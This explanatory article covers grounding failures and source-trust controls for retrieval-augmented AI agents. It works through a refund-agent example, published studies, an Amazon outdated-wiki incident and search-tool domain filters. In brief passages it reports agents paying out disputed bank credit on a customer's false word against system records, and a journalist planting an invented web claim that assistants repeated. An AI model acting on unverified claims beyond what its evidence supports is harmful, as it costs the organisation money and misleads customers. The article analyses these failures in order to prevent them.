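# Grounding and trusted-source controls for AI agents that retrieve information

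## What it means for an agent to be grounded, and how grounding fails

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that takes several steps towards a goal and can use tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. A language model by itself answers from what it learned in training. Its training data end at some date and rarely include an organisation's private records, so organisations connect their agents to outside information. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a very common arrangement, software fetches passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from.

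Grounding means tying what an agent tells people, and what it does on their behalf, to identifiable sources outside the model. A grounding failure is an answer or action that rests on wrong, outdated, irrelevant or misread content, or on no source at all. *Sentry* (2026), which describes a way for agents to recover from errors while they work, uses a narrower definition, in which a failure is a claim, plan or action that lacks support in what the agent has observed. An agent that finds an obsolete page and follows it exactly would not fail under that definition, but it would under the wider one, because the wrong answer still harms the organisation and its customer.

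### Where an agent's information comes from

Early RAG systems searched once and then answered. *SoK* (2026), a survey of newer designs, describes an agent as a sequence of decisions that combines reasoning, retrieval, memory and tools. At each step the agent can search again, query another system, or stop and answer.

Many agents search an index, which is a searchable copy of the organisation's documents. Software first cuts each document into passages, known as chunks. An embedding model then converts every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that stands for the chunk's meaning. Texts about similar things get similar lists. When a question arrives, the same model converts the question, and the software ranks the chunks by how closely their lists match it. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

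cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's embedding, d is a chunk's embedding, q · d is the result of multiplying their numbers position by position and adding the products, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the two vectors. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) scales every embedding to length 1, so q · d alone gives the score. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 against a chunk at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against a chunk at (1, 0). The agent receives the few chunks with the highest scores. Many systems add a reranker, a second step that reorders those chunks before the model sees them.

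The agent may not see whole chunks at first. In experiments from *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026), the search tool returns only each chunk's five best-matching sentences for the query, and the agent must call a separate tool to read the rest.

Web search works similarly from the agent's side, but the organisation neither wrote the pages nor controls when they change. The results also depend heavily on how the query is worded. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of agents on work tasks, included a report on failures among AI start-ups. The models searched for "AI agent startups 2025", got pages of funding announcements, and never searched for bankruptcies. All of them missed the distressed sale of one prominent company.

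An agent can also call a live system. If it looks up a purchase date in the order database, it gets the value as it stands at that moment. That database is the system of record for purchase dates, meaning the one system whose value counts as correct. Agents that make live calls still need documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests customer-service agents in a simulated bank, where the database holds accounts and transactions and some 700 documents hold the rules for acting on them.

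Finally, some agents store statements from earlier work and search them later. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tests, among other systems, a simple one that retrieves from everything it has stored and never retires a statement. In July, such a system can retrieve a note from May and treat it as current, even if the facts have changed since.

When none of these routes supplies an answer, the model answers from its training, and an organisation cannot easily see when this happens. *AlphaEval* attributes about 30% of the retrieval failures in its technology-research tasks to models that could not find current information and fell back on outdated training data without saying so.

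### One question through a refund agent

Suppose a retailer cut its return window from 60 days to 30 for purchases made from 1 June. Its web team published a new policy page, but nobody removed the old one from the index that the retailer's refund agent searches. On 25 July, a customer writes to ask for a refund on $120 headphones.

The agent first calls the order database, which returns a purchase date of 10 June, 45 days ago. It then searches the index for the return window. The old page is titled "How long do I have to return something?" and uses customers' everyday words. The new page is titled "Revised merchandise returns terms". Suppose the old page scores 0.84 for similarity and the new one 0.79, with several pages about delivery and exchanges in between. The reranker keeps the top three, and the new page drops out.

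The model now has a purchase date and a policy page that allows returns within 60 days. It compares the 45 days since purchase with the 60-day limit, tells the customer the return is in time, links to the page, and calls the payment system to refund $120. But under the policy in force, the return window closed on 10 July.

It is hard to identify a component that failed. The similarity score measures how close texts are in meaning and doesn't account for whether a policy still applies. The database returned the right date, the model did the sum correctly, and the link opens a real page that the retailer wrote.

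The steps carried different risks. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) divides a service agent's actions into saying, reading and writing, where writing means any tool call that changes a record. The refund agent read twice, sent one message and wrote once, to issue the refund. Staff can correct the message by sending another, but the payment has already left the account.

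### Faithful, current and true

People often call an answer "grounded" when they mean one of three things. An answer is faithful if it matches the sources the agent retrieved, whether or not those sources are right. A source is current if it still applies to the case at hand when the agent uses it. An answer is true if it matches the facts, which for the refund agent means the policy the retailer has in force. The refund agent could produce nearly any combination of the three.

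| The agent's answer on 25 July | What it retrieved | Faithful? | Source current? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days" | The new page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "You have 60 days" | The old page | Yes | No | No |
| "You have 30 days" | The old page; the model guessed a common figure | No | No | Yes |
| "You have 13 days" | The new page, with a typing error | Yes | Yes | No |
| "You need the receipt" | The old page; this rule did not change | Yes | No | Yes |

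The 60-day answer is the troublesome one in practice because it looks exactly like a good answer. It would pass a groundedness check, which automatically tests whether the retrieved passages support each claim. The lucky guess in the third row would fail the same check, even though it gave the customer the right information.

An answer can score well on some faithfulness metrics even if its passages don't support it. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured faithfulness with a tool that checks only for contradictions between an answer and its passages. Answers written without passages scored 0.978, higher than any answers written with them, because there were no passages to contradict.

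Whether a source is current depends on the case as well as the date. A customer who bought headphones on 20 May still has 60 days, so the old page gives that customer the right answer. But nothing on the page shows which purchases it applies to. This matters because models often defer to what they retrieve. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated evidence can lead a model to wrong answers on questions it would otherwise get right.

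### Where the fault enters

To fix a grounding failure, an organisation has to know where it began. The most detailed published classification of these failures is in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025; for EACL 2026). Leung and colleagues built a question-answering system like those that companies use and sorted its mistakes into 16 types across four stages: chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation, when the model writes its answer.

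An automatic evaluator marked 27% of answers wrong on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine. The researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed 377 errors. They traced about 43% of these to retrieval, 25% to generation, 20% to chunking and 12% to reranking. The evaluator picked the same stage as the researchers only 57.8% of the time and tended to attribute too many errors to generation, so the hand-made labels are the better guide. It classed only 34 of 832 errors as outright fabrication.

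Leung and colleagues explicitly exclude "faults in the corpus", the collection of source documents. *A Failure Taxonomy for Source-Grounded Question Answering*, an essay on the Substack of the research group TAIRC, objects that this leaves out the earliest failure. Its example is a welfare benefits assistant that retrieves perfectly from an outdated manual and is still wrong. The exclusion suits Leung and colleagues' purpose, which is to help developers find the weak component in a pipeline, and they don't claim to be exhaustive. But their evaluator judges each answer against a reference answer and documents that come with the dataset, so anyone who borrows the scheme can miss errors in those materials. If a retailer built its test questions from the old policy page, "60 days" would count as correct.

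The scheme also ends when the model has written its answer, but an agent goes on to act. The scheme therefore needs an extra stage at the start and another at the end to cover agents. Below, chunking counts as part of the index, and reranking as part of retrieval.

#### The source collection

Some failures start in the document collection, before anyone asks a question. The collection may hold an obsolete version of a document, lack the document that answers the question, or mix official policy with informal notes. The refund agent's error started this way, because nobody had removed the old page or marked it as outdated. Better search would not have helped and might have found the old page more reliably.

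Missing documents are a common form of this fault, and tests tend to overlook it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which draws on more than 150 papers, estimates that the answer is simply absent from the knowledge base in 12.7% of production failures. It adds that such gaps hardly appear in benchmarks, because their designers assume that the collection contains the answer. (It files these gaps under retrieval, although no retriever could close them.)

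#### The index

An index is a copy that can differ from the original. If the retailer had corrected the old page on its website but not yet refreshed the index, the agent would still have found 60 days, while someone who opened the link to check would have seen 30.

Splitting documents into chunks can also destroy meaning. Leung and colleagues asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The sentence with the answer used only the words "the country", and the name was in a different chunk, so the search gave the sentence a low score and missed it. The same can happen to a policy page. If the old page had begun with "These terms apply to purchases before 1 June" and the 60-day rule had landed in the next chunk, the agent would have received the rule without its limit.

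#### Retrieval

In this case the right passage is in the index but does not reach the model. The search may miss it or rank it below less relevant passages. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the question was which of two defendants had the longer prison sentence. The search found the passage with the eight-year sentence, but the reranker placed it below the cut-off, and the model named the defendant with four years. Irrelevant passages also cause wrong answers. When asked where a company's shares trade, which was not in the documents, the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange" because some highly ranked passages mentioned New York.

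The refund example has a retrieval fault as well as a source fault, because the new page was available but the system retrieved pages about delivery instead. If the model had seen both the old and new pages, it could at least have noticed the conflict.

#### The model's reading

A model can have the right passage and still give a wrong answer. It may merge facts about two different people, leave out a condition, or treat a lack of information as evidence. Leung and colleagues' system told a user that a company had raised no money in December 2018, when the documents did not cover the subject. It should have abstained, that is, declined to answer because the evidence was insufficient. *RAG grounding failures*, an entry in a list of threats from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, also describes caveats being lost because the passage was too long for the space available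 to the model.

Better retrieval does little to reduce these errors. When Leung and colleagues split the documents differently and passed more chunks to the model, total errors fell from 832 to 534, but misinterpretations only fell from 178 to 164. Shi and colleagues gave each agent exactly the documents its task required. The best model completed 39.7% of the tasks on a single attempt, compared with 25.5% for the best agent that had to search for itself. These results are for models from early 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has since listed a top score of 51.3% on the banking test.

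This test's tasks need 18.6 documents on average, and most are much more complex than a refund question. Even so, the results suggest that having the right page doesn't make an agent safe to leave unsupervised.

#### The action

An agent may also read its evidence correctly and then act in a way it does not support. *Sentry* lists cases in which the agent's action contradicts its stated plan. Shi and colleagues found that agents sometimes believed the customer over the system. In one task, the bank's software showed that a disputed transaction was still under review. The simulated customer then claimed the bank had approved the dispute, and many agents paid out the credit without checking. This accounted for about 4% of the failures they analysed. A refund agent would make the same mistake if it found the 30-day rule, saw the purchase date of 10 June, and paid anyway because the customer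 insisted they had bought the headphones in July.

#### Faults that travel

Distinguishing these places helps in deciding what to repair, but a real failure often involves several of them, and the original fault can be hard to locate afterwards. Pothuru and colleagues studied this by altering one fact in the evidence at a chosen point in a multi-step search and letting the agent carry on. When the false fact entered at the first or second search, the agent still reached the right answer about 70% of the time. When it entered at the third, the figure was 27%, based on only 48 cases.

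The 70% is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers corrupted only what the agent had seen. The document collection stayed clean, so a later search could repair the damage. If the collection itself contains the old policy page, the agent will find that page again. Pothuru and colleagues leave such lasting faults to future work.

A separate experiment introduced more visible faults, including irrelevant and stale evidence, and tested methods for tracing a wrong answer to its cause. When the fault was in the second or third search, no method identified the faulty step in more than 48% of the failed runs. The methods were given the correct answer, which an organisation investigating a live complaint may not have.

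### An outdated wiki at Amazon

In March 2026, an error of this kind, caused by an outdated page, became public at Amazon. Roytburg (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that four high-severity incidents had hit the company's retail website in one week. One of them lasted six hours and locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices. According to the Financial Times, an internal document for a meeting about the outages had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. That reference disappeared from the document before the meeting.

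Amazon published a reply disputing the coverage. The company said the week's outages were separate and unrelated, and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI. It called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user error and systems that let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

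The headline of Roytburg's article links the website's crash to the old wiki, but neither the article nor Amazon identifies which incident involved the wiki. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon attributed the six-hour disruption to a faulty code deployment. There is no good basis for blaming that outage on the wiki.

The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because the internal document concerned a trend over several months, while Amazon's reply covers the incidents of one week. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), a later Fortune article, presented both the company's explanation and the internal documents but could not resolve the disagreement, and Amazon has not published a technical account that would.

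Amazon's own account shows roughly where the fault lay. It began in the source collection, with an outdated wiki page. The word "inferred" leaves unclear whether the AI tool added a fault of its own. The page may have contained the bad advice outright, or the tool may have drawn a conclusion that the page did not support. A person then acted on the advice, so human involvement alone did not stop the error, and the surrounding systems let it spread.

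On this reading, "unrelated to AI" understates the tool's role. Last Week in AWS, a commentary site that follows the company, was sarcastic about the phrase. An engineer who opens an old wiki page may notice its date or broken links, but these cues can disappear when a tool turns the page into a direct recommendation. The company does have a point about the other causes, since an old page and a mistaken engineer could have caused an outage without any AI. Amazon reports that it has fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance, but it does not mention what happened to the wiki page.

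## Choosing the sources an agent may rely on

The retailer's agent used the old returns page for refunds in July because the page was in the index and matched the customer's wording, although nobody at the retailer had decided that it should apply. An organisation can avoid this by deciding before launch which sources the agent may use for which questions, and recording the decisions in a source register. The register lists trusted sources, which are sources the organisation has approved for a stated kind of question, and names an owner for each.

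FINOS lists "authoritative knowledge source bases" among the capabilities related to grounding failures, but an organisation still has to work out which of its sources are authoritative and for what.

### From questions to sources

Choosing sources is easier when a team starts from the questions rather than the documents. A team that starts from the documents is likely to index everything it has, including forgotten pages. The retailer could instead read a few hundred recent refund requests and sort them by the facts needed to answer them. For example, the answer to "Can I send these headphones back?" depends on the purchase date, the return window and whether the retailer has already refunded the order.

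Each of these facts needs a system of record, such as the order database for the purchase date. The return window is harder, because the same number may appear on the help page, in the staff handbook, on receipts and in confirmation emails. The retailer has to pick one text, such as the policy document its managers approve, and treat the rest as copies, which can keep the old number after the original changes.

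The register then lists an owner, who has the authority to confirm that the source is right and must tell the agent's developers when it changes. In the refund example, the web team published the new page as it was supposed to, but nobody was responsible for removing the old one. An owner of the return window itself would have had to deal with both pages.

The last step before ranking the sources is to write down what each one covers and what it leaves out. Exclusions have to be explicit because search software returns the closest passage it has, even when none applies. Suppose the returns policy covers only customers who change their minds. Unless the register lists faulty goods as an exclusion, the agent may apply the change-of-mind rule to a customer with faulty headphones.

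### Trust for a purpose

Whether a source is trustworthy depends on what the agent uses it for. The order database is an excellent source for the purchase date, but it doesn't show whether the customer has opened the box. A customer's message is good evidence of what is wrong with the product but poor evidence of what the retailer has agreed to pay.

Whether a web source is suitable can also depend on what an answer uses it for. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers to judge the sources behind AI answers about Iceland and the European Union. One reviewer flagged a source when an answer relied on it for facts, but called the same source "very appropriate" in an answer to a question about what people were saying in the public debate. The researchers' instructions similarly allowed the model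 to cite political parties and advocacy groups only for those groups' own positions.

Trusting or distrusting a whole website can also be too coarse. The reviewers flagged several pages from Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news portal, as untrustworthy, and all of them were opinion pieces by members of the public.

### When trusted sources disagree

Even a carefully compiled register will contain sources that overlap. The order database may show an order as refunded while the payment system has no record of a payment. The retailer therefore needs to set an order of precedence among sources in advance for each kind of question.

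For this question, the right rule is to use the policy in force on the purchase date. More general rules tend to fail here. Always using the newest document would have stopped the refund on the headphones from 10 June, but it would also have cut the window for the customer who bought on 20 May from 60 days to 30. Preferring live systems to documents works for dates and prices but not for permissions, because the payment system may accept a $120 refund that the customer isn't due.

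The ranking of sources also needs to include customers' statements. Otherwise the agent may believe a customer over the records, as some agents did in Shi and colleagues' simulated bank. The retailer could decide that a customer's statement never overrides the order database, but that the agent refers disputes to a member of staff, since databases also contain errors.

Some products have a built-in order of priority for sources. In Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, sources that a developer attaches to one topic take priority over sources attached to the whole agent, which serve as a fallback, according to Microsoft's *Search public data or use a Bing Custom Search for generative answers*. Because this order depends on where the developer attaches each source, a web search attached to the returns topic would take priority over the official policy attached to the whole agent.

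Applying the source ranking before the search is safer than asking the model to apply it to the results. Telling the model to prefer the current policy would not have helped the refund agent, because that policy never reached the model. Software can instead recognise a question about return windows and search only the source that ranks first for it.

### A register for the refund agent

The refund agent's register might begin with these five rows. A full version would also set a maximum age for each source.

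| Question | Source | Owner | Scope and exclusions | If sources disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the customer buy the item, and at what price? | Order database, live | Order systems manager | The retailer's own sales; excludes outside sellers on its site | Database outranks receipts and the customer's account; disputes go to staff |
| How long does the customer have to return it? | Approved returns policy: 60 days for purchases before 1 June, 30 days from that date | Returns policy manager | Change-of-mind returns; excludes faulty goods | Policy in force on the purchase date outranks help pages, emails and staff notes |
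| Has the retailer already refunded it? | Payment system, live | Payments manager | Card refunds; excludes store credit | Payment system outranks the status in the order database |
| Is the product under a safety recall? | Web pages of the safety regulator and the manufacturer | Product safety manager | Official recalls; excludes reviews and news reports | A recall on either site counts until the owner has checked it |
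| Can a customer who was in hospital when the window closed still return the item? | None | Head of customer service | No written rule | No answer and no refund; the case goes to staff |

The first row gives the headphones' purchase date as 10 June and the second gives a 30-day window, so on 25 July the agent can tell the customer that the window has closed. The fourth row shows that the more official source need not take precedence. The regulator may be more official, but a manufacturer may announce a recall first, and missing a recall does more harm than a false alarm.

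The fifth row matters most for the agent's behaviour. Without it, the agent would probably find the 30-day rule and refuse the return. That refusal would be faithful to a current source, but nobody at the retailer would have decided how to treat hardship cases. The agent might instead find another shop's generous policy on the web, or fall back on its training, as the models in *AlphaEval* did.

Instead, the agent should tell the customer that it can't decide this case, and pass it to staff with the order number, the purchase date and the customer's reason. It should not hint at the likely outcome. It should also record the question, so that the head of customer service can see how often it comes up and perhaps write a rule. But if the search failed because the policy system is down, a source still exists, and the agent can try again later.

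### Four ways to limit the choice

Organisations can limit an agent's sources more or less tightly. In a closed curated collection, the organisation writes or approves every document and the agent can search nothing else. When an answer is wrong, it is clear whom to ask, and tests are repeatable because the collection changes only when someone edits it. However, the collection needs constant upkeep and leaves some questions unanswered.

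With an allowlist, the agent searches only the websites that the organisation has chosen. This suits facts that other bodies publish and update, such as recalls. If the retailer copied the regulator's pages into its own index, the copy could go out of date. But the retailer cannot control how the content of the chosen sites changes.

Graded tiers rank sources and let the agent use a lower tier when a higher one has no answer. Some systems express the ranking as numerical weights. Tiers work well for research, where a weak source may be better than none as long as the reader can see that it is weak. They are riskier for refunds, because the agent turns to weaker sources exactly when the official one has no answer. If old staff chat messages formed a lower tier, the agent would use them to answer the hospital question.

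The open web offers the widest coverage and needs no list of approved sources, so it may be the only option for questions that nobody anticipated. But anyone who wants to mislead an agent can publish there. Einarsson and colleagues describe a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it within a day. When an agent handles private records, OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* advises running public searches and private lookups in separate requests.

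An organisation can choose different designs for different questions the same agent handles. The refund agent's register uses internal sources for the first three questions, an allowlist for recalls and no sources for the hospital case.

### Curated articles against the open web

The Icelandic study compared the most and least restrictive designs directly. It took place before the relaunch of Evrópuvefur, a service at the University of Iceland that answers the public's questions about the EU. The government funds the service but does not control its content. Iceland had scheduled a referendum for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks on joining the EU, and the service expected a new wave of questions.

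Einarsson and colleagues used language models to write 287 questions from material in the public debate, and the system answered each one twice. In the curated mode, a Google Gemini model received the closest matches from about 670 articles that experts had written for the service. In the web mode, the model ran its own searches and chose which pages to use, with instructions to prefer a list of trusted domains.

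Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the 574 answers. They scored each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

| Result | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, all reviews | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Factually accurate, where the answer addressed the question | 89% | 85% |
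| Publishable with minor edits, where the answer addressed the question | 87% | 72% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

Web search answered far more questions, mainly because the curated articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and a debate in 2026 had moved on. When the articles fell short, the model usually admitted it. Of the curated answers that failed to address the question, 87% contained a statement that the material was insufficient. Such answers also failed several other criteria, which explains why the web looks more accurate overall but not among answers that addressed the question. (The comparison in those rows is rough, since the two modes answered different sets of questions.)

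The web provided more coverage but weaker sources. Reviewers flagged 110 web citations, about one in ten, judging 87 untrustworthy and 23 irrelevant. They most often complained that a page came from a partisan outlet or was an opinion piece, or that the model had cited a second-hand report when the original was available.

The 6% and 35% in the last row measure different things. Reviewers could flag a curated article only for being out of date, because editors had already vetted it, while they could flag a web page for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. The 35% also reflects individual reviewers' opinions. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, too few to show whether they would generally agree. Still, one overly strict reviewer is unlikely to explain problems in around a third of answers.

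Einarsson and colleagues think an ordinary quality check would have missed many of these sources. Web answers with flagged sources scored somewhat lower for language, scope, hallucinations and addressing the question, but none of these differences was significant. A larger study might find a connection. Reviewers were willing to publish only 47% of the web answers with flagged sources, compared with 81% of those without, so an editor's overall judgement seems to reflect something that a checklist of surface qualities misses.

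The study argues more broadly that invented and garbled citations are becoming less common as models improve, while the problem of source trust remains. Even a system that cites perfectly can cite a bad page, which is a good reason to assess sources separately. The evidence that the problem will persist is weaker, because the study tested one service over a few months and can't show whether newer models choose better sources. Invented content had not disappeared either, since reviewers found hallucinations in about 11% of their reviews of web answers.

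Einarsson and colleagues are wary of a fixed list of approved sources because it gives whoever keeps the list a great deal of editorial power. This objection is serious for a public service during a referendum, but it matters little when a retailer decides which document states its own returns policy.

### A chatbot that uses only official guidance

The curated mode in Iceland did poorly on coverage partly because its articles were 13 years old. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services, is a better test of how well a closed collection works when an organisation maintains it. It draws only on guidance from the government's website, GOV.UK.

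After the first trial of its GOV.UK assistant, the Government Digital Service (2024) reported that answers were not accurate enough for the site and that there were a few cases of hallucination. The assistant could not answer some questions because the relevant page was too long for it to handle, and others because GOV.UK had no answer.

In two larger pilots that followed, more than 10,000 people asked roughly 26,000 questions. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. The assessors, who include subject experts, count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance. Many of the answers rated inaccurate addressed only part of the question.

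The assistant now answers 88% of the questions that fall within its scope. In the first pilot, it sometimes gave no answer because the user's wording was ambiguous, so the developers had it ask a clarifying question instead. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to the answers it gives, about 79% of in-scope questions receive an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). The service has not published that combined figure. It reports that the assistant beats widely used consumer assistants on government questions but does not give their scores.

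Accuracy came with some loss of speed, and answers took 10.7 seconds on average. Official guidance also cannot meet every request. Some people wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal records, and the assistant has no link to those records. The eventual aim is to transfer these users to the right department.

The Government Digital Service (2026) opened the assistant to GOV.UK app users on 26 March to see how people used it before advertising it. Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users by the full launch in May, and that they could choose whether to turn the assistant on.

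That month LITRG, a British group that campaigns on tax for people on low incomes, tried the assistant on common tax questions. It found some results encouraging and others limited, and warned that relying on government guidance doesn't make every answer accurate or complete. The pilot figures support the warning. A closed collection keeps out partisan blogs, but the model can still misread the documents in it.

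### What web filters can enforce

For questions that do need the web, such as recalls, the organisation has to keep the agent on the approved sites. Listing those sites in the model's instructions is the easiest method, but it works badly. In a separate experiment, Einarsson and colleagues ran their 287 questions with and without the list of trusted domains. The list raised the share of citations to those domains from 12% to only 21%. Citations to other sites weren't necessarily bad, but an organisation that needs the agent to stay on the list can't rely on this method.

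Domain filters are settings in the search tool, so they don't depend on the model following instructions. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes them for Claude, and Microsoft offers them in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, added filters for individual searches in August 2026 (*Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering*, 2026). Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* documents only a way to exclude domains, but the company's *Grounding with Exa web search*, which covers a partner's search engine, shows settings for both including and excluding them.

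| Provider | Allow only chosen domains | Block chosen domains | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Up to 100 domains per list; subdomains included |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | One list or the other in each request; search can be limited to part of a site |
| AWS | Yes | Yes | Up to 100 domains per list; can also filter by publication date |
| Microsoft Foundry | Yes | Yes | An allow-list or a block-list |
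| Google Cloud, Google Search | Not documented | Yes | The partner search accepts both |

One workaround for a tool that can't restrict searches to chosen sites is to change the source it searches. In the Google developer forum thread *How to enable domain filtering in Gemini search grounding?*, a reply to Tian_Zhh suggests using Google's separate enterprise search product. The organisation then has another index to maintain.

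Filters can operate at two levels, one for the administrator and one for each search. AWS's *Domain and publish date filters for Web Search on AgentCore* explains how its software combines them:

allowed domains = A ∩ R

blocked domains = B ∪ S

A and B are the administrator's lists of allowed and blocked domains, and R and S are the corresponding lists in the search request. A search can reach a domain only if it is on both allowed lists (∩) and on neither blocked list (∪). Suppose the retailer's administrator allows the sites of the safety regulator and two manufacturers. If the agent asks to search one of those manufacturers' sites and a discussion forum, the tool searches the manufacturer's site and drops the forum without an error message. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation describes the same principle, that a request can narrow the administrator's list but never widen it.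 In that version, however, a conflict produces an error, which developers are more likely to notice than a missing result.

Whether a source filter is strictly enforced depends on who sets it for each search. In one AWS example, a company serves 200 business customers, each with its own approved sources. AWS promises that the healthcare customer's agent "will never cite Reddit or WebMD". But the sample code puts each customer's list into the model's instructions and relies on the model to pass it on, and AWS says in a note that this "isn't hard enforcement". To enforce the filter strictly, the company needs to use the administrator's list or have its own code add the filter to every search.

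Strict enforcement also makes mistakes in the list more harmful. The Icelandic researchers' list of trusted domains left out RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The omission did little harm when the list was used as a preference, since RÚV received 50 citations in the experiment both with the list and without it. Used as a strict allowlist, the same list would have excluded RÚV completely.

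Domain filters can't evaluate individual pages. Even if the retailer had limited its agent to its own website, the old returns page would have passed, because both versions were on the same site. Anthropic's search filter can target a section of a site, but its separate tool for opening pages matches only whole domains. Blocking the site's archive section would keep archived pages out of the search results, but the agent could still open one directly. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists an address, a title, the date of the last update and encrypted content for each result, but no quality rating.

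Filtering by date only partly replaces judgement, because it can exclude valid pages. AWS's filter uses publication dates and discards pages with no recognisable date, which could include a valid recall notice. If the retailer published its new returns page on 1 June, a filter for the past 30 days would have hidden it on 25 July, even though the policy was in force. The search engine's index may also lack an approved site or hold only an old version of it. Microsoft tells customers of its custom Bing search how to request a new crawl of a site when the index is out of date.

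Filters may also fail to exclude blocked domains. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported that blocked domains still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. This is one person's report about one small model, but any organisation can run the same check. OpenAI's tool can return every address the model consulted, often more than the answer cites, and the retailer can compare these with its own list. For agents that don't need the web, developers can leave OpenAI's search tool switched off, and asking for a search in the prompt does not turn it on.

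## Grading and weighting sources of unequal quality

The source register works when the retailer can name one approved source for a question, but some questions have no such source. Suppose the retailer's buyers ask a research agent whether the battery in a headphone model overheats. The agent finds a magazine's laboratory test, a news report about that test, a forum thread and ten shopping blogs. All of these might help, but the buyers want the agent to give the laboratory test more weight than the forum thread, so someone has to grade the sources.

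### What a grade should measure

Authorship is the easiest thing to check. A named author or organisation gives readers someone to hold responsible and often shows whether the writer knows the subject. It also matters whether a source has an editorial process for checking pages before publication and correcting them afterwards.

The reliability of material can vary within one website. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, gives several examples. The German broadcaster ARD asked why AI assistants had cited its user forums when it had news articles on the same subjects. Google's Gemini answered a serious question about Elon Musk by presenting jokes from a satirical Radio France segment as fact.

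A grade should also reflect whether a source is primary or derived. The magazine measured the battery itself, so its test is primary. The news report is derived, and its writer may have dropped a condition, such as the room temperature. In the same answer about Musk, Gemini relied on a Wikipedia page that credited a claim to "some media outlets" and cited a newspaper article behind a paywall, so a reader could not find out who first made the claim.

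Primary sources can be one-sided. When a Belgian broadcaster asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited only the Kremlin and a Russian embassy. The journalist who assessed the answer noted that these pages left out the constitutional changes that had helped Putin stay in office. Similarly, a headphone manufacturer is the best source for its battery's capacity but a weak one for whether the battery overheats.

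A source's track record is how often it has been right on similar questions. This is good evidence of reliability, but someone has to record how often the source was right, and a good record on one subject may be weak evidence on another.

### Ten copies of one claim

The remaining criterion is independence. Suppose all ten blogs report that the battery overheats, but nine of them copied the claim from the first. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true:

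odds afterwards = odds before × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

Suppose the buyers start with a 10% chance that the battery overheats, or odds of 1 to 9. A blog is three times as likely to report overheating if the battery has the fault as if it doesn't. One such report raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. Ten independent reports would multiply the original odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and make the fault almost certain. If the other nine blogs copied the first without checking its claim, their reports add no evidence and the chance stays at 25%.

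Language models can get this badly wrong. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products. The models could not know the answers from training, and the researchers invented the sources as well. They measured how far the source labels moved a model towards one answer:

source preference = P(answer A with labels) − P(answer A without labels)

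The models initially favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Schuster and colleagues then showed the models one social media user's table twice and a government agency's table once. Every model favoured the repeated table, with an average shift of 30 percentage points towards it. Attributing the two copies to different users had a similar effect, at 34 points. But when the researchers listed both users above a single copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's answer. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

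An instruction to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Extra training worked better and removed up to 79% of the effect in one small model. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to choose without writing out their reasoning, so newer agents may do better.

An organisation can have software merge copies before the model sees them, rather than rely on the model. Shared wording, shared mistakes and links to the same page suggest a common origin. The agent could then receive the blogs' claim once, with a list of the sites that repeat it. Independent tests should stay as separate passages, since merging them would hide real agreement. Schuster and colleagues warn that removing duplicates is harder in real collections than in their experiment, and that the software must consider sources. Otherwise it might delete the original and keep a blog's copy.

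### Multiplying similarity by a reliability prior

Once an organisation has grades, it can build them into the search. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, test a very simple method. They give each type of source a reliability prior, a number set in advance for how far to trust that type, and multiply it by the similarity score:

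score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here sim(q, d) is the similarity between question q and document d, and λ(s) is the prior for the document's source type s.

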